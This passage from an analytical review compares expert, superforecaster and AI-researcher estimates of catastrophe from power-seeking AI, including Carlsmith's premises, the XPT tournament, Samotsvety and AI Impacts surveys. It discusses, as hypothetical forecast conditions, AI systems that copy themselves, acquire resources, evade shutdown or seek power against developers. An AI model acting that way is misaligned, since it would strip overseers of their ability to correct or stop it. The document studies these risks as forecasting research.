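Garfinkel's doubts start earlier, at premise 3. He imagines an AI that learns from human feedback to avoid violence and to avoid a door marked as a fire exit. In a new building it is still non-violent but walks through other fire exits, because it had only ever seen the one. It has failed to learn what its designers wanted, but it isn't seeking power. Many failures might be like this, so we couldn't conclude that a system is dangerous just because its objectives are wrong. He also notes that only some faults come naturally to a technology. It would be easy to make exploding trousers by filling the pockets with gunpowder, but no sensible way of making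 trousers leads to explosions. Garfinkel considers it an open question whether an AI that kills everyone is more like exploding trousers or a plane that crashes. Carlsmith liked the comparison and said that if power-seeking turned out not to be natural for strategically aware planners, "things are really looking up".

The low answers to premise 6 are harder to interpret, because there are serious reasons for them but some may also come from misreading the question. Tarsney thought it plausible that in some of these futures humans ought to have handed over power but had refused to. Aschenbrenner thought the values of the systems in charge would probably be only slightly wrong, and might even be better than ours. In 2022, nine superforecasters gave 95% or more, while five gave 10% or less, at least on one reading of the question. This split suggests that some in the lower group may have estimated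 the chance as of today, without assuming that AI had already disempowered nearly everyone. The anonymous computer scientist among the invited reviewers gave this premise less than 0.1% and may have misread it in the same way. If so, the 40% in the final forecast is too low, but even 95% would raise the product only to 0.5%.

### AGI and loss of control

Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters four questions that don't use Carlsmith's premises. In the final round, their median estimates of the chance that AGI will exist were 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Their median estimate was 6% for the chance that, if AGI exists by 2070, loss of control over it will drive humanity extinct or drastically curtail its future by 2200.

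Multiplying 40% by 6% gives 2.4%, more than twice the 1% that the same group gave for Carlsmith's scenario and over ten times the product of their answers to his premises. The two estimates can be consistent because they cover different events. Carlsmith's period ends in 2070, while the other question's runs until 2200, so AGI built in 2069 would have 131 years to cause a catastrophe. The other question also doesn't require strong incentives, difficult alignment or a trillion dollars of damage, so it should include some routes to catastrophe that Carlsmith's premises leave out.

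The 2.4% is narrower in other ways, because it omits catastrophes from AGI first built after 2070 and from APS systems that fall short of AGI. The second category may be large, because the superforecasters put the chance that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 at 80%, twice their figure for AGI existing by then. Part of that gap arises because a system can be feasible without having been built. The rest presumably comes from Carlsmith's low bar for advanced capability.

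We can't subtract 1% from 2.4% and treat the difference as the risk from longer time horizons or from systems that aren't agentic. It's also unclear how much the superforecasters' doubts about agency affected the 6%. Someone who expects AGI to be a tool might give a low answer for that reason alone.

### How much the answers can tell us

Neither group is a sample of any larger population. Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, who include people known for their views on AI risk, and it paid the superforecasters to work on a report by its own employee. Twelve reviewers are enough to show the kinds of disagreement that exist, but inviting one or two different people could have moved the median total from 2.75% to 1% or 10%. The median for incentives is less sensitive to who was invited, because four of the eleven answers are exactly 80% and two are higher.

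Reading Carlsmith first may partly explain that agreement. All the respondents had his report, which gives his own probabilities at the end, and the questionnaire repeated his arguments for premise 2 just before asking about it. Aschenbrenner's answers to premises 2, 3 and 4 are identical to Carlsmith's. He may have agreed with all three, but people who have no firm view often stay close to a number they have just seen. If a group had estimated the strength of incentives without reading the report, their estimates might have varied more or centered on a number other than 80%.

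The superforecasters have a better claim to be good at assigning probabilities, but their record is on questions that resolve within a few years. There is little evidence of how well it carries over to technical subjects like AI or to events decades away. Carlsmith wrote that he had moved somewhat towards their view, but not heavily. Their written arguments had not persuaded him much, he was unsure how far to defer to their numbers on long-term questions, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people are less worried than he is. These reasons are reasonable, although anyone who disagreed with the superforecasters could give them. They apply equally to the superforecasters' 90% for incentives, which Carlsmith's supporters might be tempted to quote without the 5% for disempowerment.

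The premises are also loosely worded, as Open Philanthropy acknowledged when it asked for rough probabilities of "imprecisely operationalized claims". One superforecaster gave two sets of answers, one for each of two definitions of strategic awareness. The questionnaire also gives no threshold for what counts as a strong incentive.

In August 2025, in the discussion that followed Yudkowsky's complaint about the premise, someone offered to bet against the commenter who put premise 2 at about 90%. The person offering the bet thought the premise would be true if people were spending more than $1 billion a year on building APS systems, and had trouble imagining a definition that existing efforts didn't already satisfy. The commenter replied that he had meant much more than $1 billion, and that he was thinking of the time when APS systems become feasible. By then, he said, some other kind of AI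 might be more competitive, perhaps one that plans without an accurate model of what power would let it do. On reflection, he thought his answer might be nearer 95%, depending on the exact wording of the question.

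## Forecasts that ask about catastrophe without stating the premise

Carlsmith's reviewers had to give a probability for each of his premises. Other forecasters have estimated only how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by a certain date, deciding for themselves what kind of AI might do it.

Unlike Carlsmith's product, such an estimate covers every route to catastrophe, including those nobody has thought of, so no probability has to be added for omitted routes. But it is a single number, so a reader can't tell how much of it comes from agentic systems.

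### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other threats to humanity. They worked alone at first and then in teams, with prizes for persuasive explanations. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 soon enough to reward it, so the Institute also scored participants on how well they predicted each other's answers.

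The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and asked about extinction separately. These were the median forecasts for AI:

| AI causes | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that months of argument did not bring the two groups into agreement, as the organisers had hoped they would. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk before. One participant complained that the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. The experts were also more likely to have attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which gives AI risk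 a high priority (42%, compared with 9% of the superforecasters).

Carlsmith's estimate may have influenced the results even though the tournament didn't use his premises. The background material on AI showed participants seven earlier forecasts, including his, and four of the seven were exactly 5%. One participant recalled that roughly an eighth of their group had used his method with their own numbers. Those people probably estimated the probability of the agency premise, but the published medians don't show those estimates.

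### What a single number leaves open

The tournament's questions about AI don't require the system to plan or to understand power, so a catastrophe caused by a weakly agentic system would count, as would an accident. Misuse is harder to classify because it depends on what counts as AI causing an event. If terrorists used an AI to design a virus, one forecaster might attribute the deaths to AI and another to the virus or the terrorists.

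Suppose two forecasters both put the chance of extinction at 3%. The first thinks the agency premise is 60% likely to be true, and that extinction has a 5% chance of happening if it is true and no chance if it is false. The second thinks the chance of extinction is 3% whatever kind of AI people build. If they learned that nobody would ever build agentic systems, the first should lower her estimate to zero and the second should keep his at 3%. To tell them apart, we would need to ask how likely they think the agency premise is, and how likely they think extinction is if the premise is true.

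The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) or transformative AI would arrive by 2070. The increase shows how much their estimates depended on AI capability. They may have assumed that such an AI would be an agent, but that wasn't part of the question.

These forecasts also leave out catastrophes that kill too few people to meet the tournament's thresholds. One example is AI systems permanently taking control but leaving nearly everyone alive, which Carlsmith would count as disempowerment. This may be one reason the Good Judgment superforecasters gave his scenario a 1% chance by 2070, while the tournament's superforecasters gave extinction by any AI route only a 0.38% chance by 2100.

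### A second attempt at agreement

In April and May 2023, the Institute brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eleven "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and eleven "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers and other researchers with knowledge of AI. The two groups argued on a forum and in video calls for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

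The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept either world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them cited the policy response to AI after GPT-4's release rather than anything the sceptics had said. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

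This definition excludes a takeover that leaves a large population and a working economy. The Institute wanted something closer to Ord's idea of existential catastrophe, but couldn't find satisfactory criteria for an unrecoverable dystopia. Because of the exclusion, at least one of the six lowered their forecast of catastrophe after moving some probability to "takeover".

Misuse and accidents seem to count, because in a separate survey about the next thousand years, the study listed extinction that AI causes intentionally, unintentionally or through misuse as three separate outcomes, along with large falls in population or well-being. The concerned group put the total chance of these outcomes at 40%, and the sceptics at 30%. The groups were much closer on whether AI would eventually do great harm than on whether it would do so this century.

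They also agreed about capability. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Rosenberg and colleagues trace the disagreement partly to how soon AI will be far beyond humans in every relevant domain, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. Most of these questions concern what happens after someone builds a capable system. But Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask for the probability of the agency premise, so some of the sceptics may have doubted that too.

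### Would signs of autonomy change their minds?

The participants also looked for events that could happen by 2030 and would change their forecasts. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. They also considered ideas from a related project, *Conditional Trees*, for which McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters. Several of the events they chose involve autonomy or power-seeking.

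| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Risk if it happens / doesn't | Sceptics: chance of event | Risk if it happens / doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 30% / 17.8% | 5% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| An AI autonomously and intentionally changes or heavily influences an election result | 2% | 20% / 20.9% | 0.3% | 1% / 0.10% |
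| Four peer-reviewed papers show AI models developing the subgoals that instrumental convergence predicts | 65% | 21% / 21% | 14% | 0.15% / 0.10% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may come from different people.

The first event would make the median sceptic ten times as worried, but the sceptics thought it very unlikely. It would barely change the concerned group's median, which doesn't mean they thought autonomy was unimportant, because they disagreed about how to interpret the finding. Some would worry more because dangerous AI was arriving sooner than expected, while others would be reassured that evaluators had caught it by 2030, when there was still time to act.

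The study's calculations for one pair of participants show how a conditional forecast can divide up a total. A concerned participant, whom the study calls Yael, put the risk of catastrophe at 22.9%. Yael gave the evaluators' finding a 31.5% chance and said the risk would be 30.5% if it happened. The risk without the finding must then be

(0.229 − 0.315 × 0.305) ÷ 0.685 = 19.4%.

So about 9.6 of Yael's 22.9 points, or 42%, come from futures in which evaluators make this discovery by 2030. For Blake, a sceptic whose total was 0.20%, the share is about 17%. Blake gave the discovery itself a 15% chance, so learning whether it happened would barely change Blake's estimate of the risk.

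If the evaluators did make the discovery, the gap between Yael and Blake would grow from 22.7 points to about 30. If they didn't, it would shrink to about 19 points, because Yael would be less worried. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap by only about one point, but this was still the best indicator the study found for reducing disagreement between the groups.

The same calculation would work for the agency premise, but Yael's 42% can't serve as the probability of that premise. Agentic systems might not appear until after 2030, or might exist by then without being able to survive on their own. James, a sceptic, also pointed out that the systems might only just pass the test, and that the question doesn't require them to harm anyone.

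The papers on instrumental convergence would change neither group's view much. One concerned participant said that such results are not very difficult to produce. Gus, a sceptic, expected more such results and concluded that "AI will not be trusted to be agentic". If Gus is right, evidence that agents seek power could lower the total risk by discouraging people from deploying them, even if Carlsmith's premise about incentives is true.

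For both groups, the most informative event before 2030 was a change of mind among people they already trusted. The sceptics wanted to know whether superforecasters would become more worried, and the concerned group whether well-known alignment researchers would become less worried.

### Samotsvety's question about takeover

Samotsvety is a forecasting group whose members have strong records on public forecasting platforms. In 2022, eleven of them estimated the probability of "misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring pre-APS-AI catastrophe". Their combined answer was 25%, and individual answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%.

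This question uses Carlsmith's term APS, which effectively makes the agency premise part of the outcome. It would count a takeover that killed nobody, but not an accident or a terrorist attack that used AI, however many people died. The Institute's questions do the reverse, so neither kind of forecast includes everything the other does.

The word "barring" excludes only futures in which some catastrophe happens before APS systems exist, though a reader could take it to mean that the forecasters assumed such systems would be built. The same group gave transformative AI an 81% chance of arriving by 2100, "barring pre-TAI catastrophe", and would have answered 100% if the phrase meant that the technology was certain to arrive. The 25% estimate is therefore already lowered by the chance that nobody builds APS systems. It also excludes any futures in which a weakly agentic system destroys civilisation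 first.

The same eleven people answered a broader question for the FTX Foundation. They put the chance of any existential catastrophe from AI at 38%, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. Eli Lifland, who co-founded Samotsvety and reviewed Carlsmith's report, noted that this question included catastrophes other than misaligned takeovers. He considered the addition "non-negligible" but still gave most weight to takeovers.

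We can't subtract one answer from the other, because only the 38% is conditional on AGI. The group gave AGI a 32% chance within 20 years and a 73% chance by 2100, so its probability for 2070 was presumably in between. Multiplying by 38% gives between 12% and 28%, a range that includes 25%, so we can't work out from these forecasts how much probability the group gave the other routes.

Samotsvety's members were much more worried than the superforecasters in the tournament. Most had read at least part of Carlsmith's report and had discussed it section by section. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Good Judgment superforecasters also read it and gave 1%. Samotsvety also had more ties to effective altruism. The five members who hadn't been highly engaged in that movement before they joined gave 14% for a takeover and 23% for the broader question.

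### The expert panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a panel of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the project as a series of monthly surveys. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel answered the questions about catastrophe that appear in the Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

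The 10% threshold is the same as in 2022, but this time the experts gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress in AI up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Progress in AI by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
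| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These medians are a better guide to current expert opinion than the tournament's 12%, which predates ChatGPT. Even with rapid progress, the median for 2100 is slightly lower than the AI experts' median in 2022. But the Institute recruited a different and broader group, so the difference doesn't show that anyone became less worried.

To get an overall figure, a reader would have to decide how likely each scenario is. The panel's first report seemed to help with that, but the Institute later corrected its account of the question, which had asked panellists to predict others' judgments. If the risk rises steadily with the speed of progress, the overall figure should lie between the figures for the slow and rapid scenarios.

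The 2026 question asks about catastrophes "directly caused by AI". This doesn't require an agent, but panellists could disagree about whether "directly" covers misuse. Their explanations show that they also disagreed about attribution more generally. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI. Those who gave AI a larger share argued that it is becoming part of every route to catastrophe. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right. Two experts could therefore expect the same pandemic or war but give different forecasts, because only one would attribute it to AI.

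The panel also considered a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. As causes, they most often mentioned cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. They mentioned transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often. Most of these could happen without a strategically aware planner, so forecasters were willing to count accidents and misuse as harm from AI. But the same causes may not dominate their forecasts for a catastrophe, which would have to kill more than 800 million people.

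Another survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), came closer to the subject of agents because it covered progress on a benchmark that measures how long a task AI can complete. The benchmark is from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Longer tasks usually need more planning, but a system could do well on the benchmark without using any understanding of power.

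The experts' forecasts for the slow scenario may include some risk from agents, so they may not measure the remainder, even though an AI that only assists people sounds like a tool. Their 2% forecast runs to 2100, but the scenario describes AI only up to 2030, which leaves another seventy years for people to build agentic systems. The 0.08% forecast for 2030 avoids that problem, but an assistant can still make plans and carry them out, as Carlsmith thought the AI agents of early 2025 already did in weak forms. An expert could therefore expect slow progress, think the agency premise true, and include a small risk from agents even in the 0.08%.

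## Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys collect answers from far more people than forecasting tournaments do, but people put much less thought into each answer. Respondents take about 15 minutes to complete the longest-running survey of AI researchers, which AI Impacts has run four times. AI Impacts is a research project led by Katja Grace, who also wrote *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

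The respondents had recently published at leading AI conferences or, since 2023, in one leading journal. Most have no special interest in AI risk, which makes them a useful contrast to Carlsmith's reviewers. They were not given his report or asked to accept his premises.

### Loss of control compared with AI in general

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey. Each respondent saw one of three versions, chosen at random, of a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The versions differed in the cause and the period.

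| Cause of the catastrophe | 2022 mean | 2022 median | 2023 mean | 2023 median | Answers in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% | 5% | 1,321 |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% | 10% | 661 |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | not asked | not asked | 14.4% | 5% | 655 |

Advances in AI could cause extinction if humans lose control of it, or in other ways, such as terrorists using AI to design a virus. The question about control therefore describes a narrower event than the general question, but respondents gave it higher probabilities in both years.

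One person couldn't consistently give both medians, 10% for extinction through loss of control and 5% for extinction through AI by any route. The second probability includes the first, so it must be at least as high. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this kind of mistake the conjunction fallacy in 1983.

No respondent gave inconsistent answers, because different people answered the two questions. The group asked about control might by chance have included more worried people, but chance is not a very good explanation for its higher estimates. If every researcher were consistent, each one's answer about control would be no higher than their answer about AI in general, and the same would be true of the median and mean for the whole population. Random groups of this size should come close to following that rule. The means in 2023 differ by 3.2 percentage points, or about 2.7 standard errors,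 and a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred surveys. The gap in 2022 was in the same direction, but the groups were so small that it would prove little by itself.

The wording probably changed the answers. A named cause may be easier to imagine than "future AI advances", a phrase that could bring to mind better medicine. Some respondents may have assumed that people would be unable to control AI and estimated only what would follow. Others may have thought that being unable to control advanced AI already amounts to severe disempowerment, so they would have had less to doubt.

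The medians also exaggerate the difference, because people tend to answer in round numbers. Between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave an answer of at least 10%, depending on the version of the question. The 51.4% must be for the version about control, since only that version had a median as high as 10%. So a difference of at most about ten percentage points in the share of respondents was enough to double the median.

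We can't calculate the risk from everything other than loss of control by subtracting the mean answer about control from the mean general answer, because the result is minus 3.2 percentage points. We also can't treat the 10% answer about control as the risk from agentic systems, because people can lose control of something that has no plans. For example, a government might rely on forecasting software until no official understood the government's policies well enough to change them. The results suggest that AI researchers don't think of loss of control as a small part of the danger, but they don't show what kind of AI the researchers had in mind.

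### An inconsistency within the same group

Nearly all respondents answered another question about catastrophe, which assumed that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point. Grace and colleagues define this as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their definition doesn't mention planning.

Respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). The extremely bad category got a mean of 9% and a median of 5%. That mean is 7 points lower than the 16.2% for the general question about extinction, even though the category is at least as broad and respondents had to assume the existence of the kind of AI that seems most likely to cause a catastrophe. The mean was probably lower because respondents had to spread their probability over five outcomes.

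The effect of the question's format is more than twice as large as the difference between answers to the questions about losing control of AI and about AI in general. It also seems less stable over time. The mean for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, while the means for the questions about extinction hardly changed. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) mentions that Zhang and colleagues found a median of 2% with a similar question, whereas AI Impacts had found 5% in both 2016 and 2022. A difference of a few points could therefore reflect effects like these rather than doubts about agency.

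### Will future systems seek power?

Another part of the 2023 survey relates more closely to the agency premise. Grace and colleagues asked roughly 650 respondents how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The respondents thought most of the traits fairly likely. For example, 82.3% considered it likely or very likely that some systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance.

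The researchers may have doubted the agency premise, but a respondent could expect APS systems everywhere by 2043 and still give this trait a low probability, since a system can understand power without trying to gain it. The trait could also be present for reasons unrelated to misalignment. For example, a program that breaks into an enemy's computers on a general's orders is taking actions to attain power.

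The answers to this question don't conflict with the 10% estimate for extinction through loss of control, because they are about what at least some systems will do by 2043, while the 10% estimate has no time limit.

Grace and colleagues also described to researchers an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of those who read the description, 54% thought the problem was very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. These answers lend some support to Carlsmith's third premise, on the difficulty of alignment. But the researchers didn't generally think that working on this problem now was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

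### The latest answers

The current figures come from the December 2024 round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment rose from 5% to 10%, and the mean rose to 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined the answers to all three versions of the question, the mean was 18.2%. About 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

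The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% overstates the change in opinion. Roughly half of the respondents now give 10% or more, so a small change of opinion, or a slightly different group of respondents, could move the median back to 5%. The mean rose by only about 2 points, to 18.2%. The most worried quarter of respondents account for at least 6 of those 18.2 points, even if none of them answered more than 25%.

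The combined mean is almost the same as the mean for the general question, but it doesn't show whether the question about control still gets higher answers. In 2023, the other two versions had a combined mean of 16.9%, also close to the general version's 16.2%, even though their separate means were five points apart.

Researchers now gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, compared with 2047 in the 2023 survey. If they expected the same technology only sooner, their estimate of the risk over all time needn't have changed, though there would be fewer years to prepare. Portfolio also reports a date of 2098 for the automation of every occupation. The two milestones sound nearly identical, and AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap.

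AI Impacts published the survey answers 21 months after researchers gave them. Researchers answering today would have much more experience with AI agents, which could change their views of agency as well as of risk.

### Who takes part

In the 2024 round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%, compared with 15% in 2023. It then removed responses from people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. If researchers who worry about AI were more likely to respond, the published risk estimates would be too high.

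AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to doubt that people worried about AI were heavily overrepresented among respondents. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and AI Impacts offered $50 to attract people who might otherwise not have taken part. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many could have come from the AI safety community.

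The best evidence against selection bias comes from respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought. Their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%, and they are unlikely to have joined the survey to express alarm.

This rules out the simplest explanation, that activists produced the result. A milder bias is harder to exclude. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If people with that view were 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up slightly less than half of all researchers, and the median for all researchers would be below 5%. Response rates do vary that much between some groups, with women taking part at about two-thirds of the overall rate. Nobody has found a difference of this size between worried and unworried researchers, but it would be hard to detect because 85% of those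 invited did not respond.

Some known biases would instead lower the surveys' risk estimates. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond and gave higher estimates of the risk. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the 2024 round, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to find people to survey.

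Who is asked can matter far more than any of this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered an adapted version of the general question. Their mean before the event began was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. The question differed a little, and they picked from ranges instead of writing a number, but the obvious explanation for much of the gap is that these people had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk.

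Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey asked two differently worded questions about the risk. In the discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, which reported the findings, a reader suggested that respondents may have been influenced by knowing that the survey came from him. The AI Impacts surveys have less of this problem. Some researchers recognise the name of Katja Grace, who runs them, but when she tried invitations with different logos in 2022, the response rates were similar.

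### What the researchers know, and what they mean by 5%

Many respondents may never have encountered the argument that relies on the agency premise. Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, have had limited exposure to the main concepts of AI safety. A researcher who has never heard of instrumental convergence can still have a sensible view of how AI will develop. But if she estimates a 5% chance of catastrophe, we shouldn't assume that she multiplied the probability that people will build strategic planners by the probability that such planners would seek power.

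Researchers who have thought more about the subject give slightly higher estimates. In 2023, those who had thought a lot or a great deal about it gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. This may be because thinking about the subject made them more worried, or because people who were already worried thought about it more. One table in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* wrongly shows a much bigger difference. It reports that 71% of the people who had thought most gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, but another table gives the same people a median of 5% for that outcome.

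In 2023, about 55% of surveyed AI researchers said that concerns about future risks from AI are due to a large extent, or almost entirely, to misunderstandings of AI research. This is compatible with a median estimate of a 5% chance of catastrophe, since a researcher can think that the public worries for bad reasons and that there are also a few good reasons to worry.

People who write "5%" may not mean one in twenty. Karger and colleagues, who ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, found that college graduates gave estimates of AI risk nearly six orders of magnitude lower when the question asked for odds of one in some number and included examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning (about 1 in 300,000). If AI researchers responded the same way, their 5% could become less than one in ten million.

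AI Impacts finds it hard to believe that its respondents wrote 5% when they meant a tiny probability. Someone who meant one in a million and felt they had to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many others wrote 10%, 25% or 50%, and it would be odd if all of them meant tiny probabilities too. These are good reasons to think that the typical researcher considers the risk more than negligible, but they are less useful for telling whether that researcher would put it at 2% or 10%.

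Even respondents who are careful with numbers may have different outcomes in mind. AI Impacts included disempowerment in its questions to cover any future that is effectively the end of humanity, and it admits that it can't tell how much of the answer is about literal extinction. Some respondents wrote that they were thinking of other things. The difference between extinction and disempowerment matters to the premise about agentic systems because killing everyone seems to require either something trying to do it or an extraordinary accident, while gradual disempowerment may require neither.

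### Asking how it would happen

Measuring how much of the risk researchers attribute to agents requires asking them how a catastrophe would come about. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked this of researchers in AI safety and governance, who divided existential risk from AI among several scenarios, only some of which require strategic agents.

The advantage of this design is that each respondent's shares have to add up. If a researcher puts the total risk at 10% and assigns 60% of it to takeovers by AI systems with plans of their own, she has put 6 percentage points on routes that need the agency premise and at most 4 on the rest. This design therefore can't produce the negative remainder that comes from comparing two of AI Impacts' questions. But the division is reliable only if the scenarios are described clearly, because a war, for example, might or might not involve planning systems, and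 the respondent has to know which is meant.

AI Impacts also asks about specific dangers, but only how much concern each deserves over the next thirty years. In the 2024 round, according to Portfolio, 83% of researchers thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% thought the same of the manipulation of public opinion. Between 69% and 72% had that level of concern about inequality, authoritarian control and dangerous groups getting powerful tools, and 46% had it about powerful AI with badly set goals.

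People are more likely to be concerned about what humans will do with AI than about what AI will do by itself, but they may not think human misuse is the larger *existential* risk. As Grace and colleagues point out, a danger can deserve concern because it is likely or because it would be terrible, and the survey answers mix the two. False information, for example, is already common, but few people expect it to end civilisation. Portfolio mentions another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This result is also compatible with a median risk estimate of 10%, because most people worry more about things that are likely to happen to them than about a one-in-ten chance of disaster at some unknown date.

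Later surveys show the same concern about human misuse. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts rate risks anonymously, see each other's reasoning and revise their ratings. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. For 18 of those risks, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10% if the world carries on as usual.

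"Catastrophic" has a much weaker meaning here than in the questions about extinction. More than a million deaths would qualify, as would losses above $100 billion, which is a tenth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise. The 18 probabilities can't be added together, because one cyberattack could count under several headings. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, when the experts named their three greatest concerns, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% the centralisation of power and 22.1% disinformation. Another 21.6% named dangerous capabilities, which might belong to an agent or to a tool used by a criminal.

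In a smaller 2026 poll, Cybernews asked 103 researchers about a risk closer to loss of control. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, reports that 30.4% found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3% found this somewhat plausible. Most respondents nevertheless saw the main dangers in how people might use AI. The sample is too small for the exact percentages to mean much. Also, a system can contribute to its own improvement without having any strategy for gaining power.

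Interviews let researchers explain their views, but the samples are even smaller. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, conducted in August and September 2025. Twenty of them considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They most often raised concerns about the concentration of power and rapid progress out of public view, and 17 expected companies or governments to keep the most capable systems for their own use.

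A researcher who fears that people will use AI to concentrate power may still be relying on the agency premise, even though people are the ones seeking power. The best tool for taking over a country might be an AI that plans, understands power and does exactly what its owner wants. Such a catastrophe would depend on the agency premise, so it wouldn't belong in the remainder. It wouldn't belong in Carlsmith's 5% either, because the AI would be seeking power as its designers intended.

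## Estimates that count risk from weakly agentic systems separately

The surveys and tournaments had no question about how much risk would remain if nobody built agentic systems. But a few people have split up their own estimates, and some of the components depend on agents much less than others. Components other than an AI takeover add 5 to 50 percentage points. Part of that spread comes from different views about whether people would correct a problem if no AI system resisted the correction.

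### Why systems that don't seek power may be easier to correct

Carlsmith contrasts a power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread or to avoid the clean-up. An AI that doesn't seek power is more like the contamination, since it has only the power it started with and won't fight to keep it. Carlsmith finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice, contain and correct a problem with such a system before it became existential, so he expects most of the danger to come from systems that seek power.

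This is a good argument about the systems themselves, but correcting a failure also depends on what the systems leave behind. Carlsmith notes that pathogens and computer viruses resemble power-seeking AI more closely than nuclear waste does, because they copy themselves, though without intelligence. If a weakly agentic program helped someone design a pathogen, switching off the program would not remove the pathogen.

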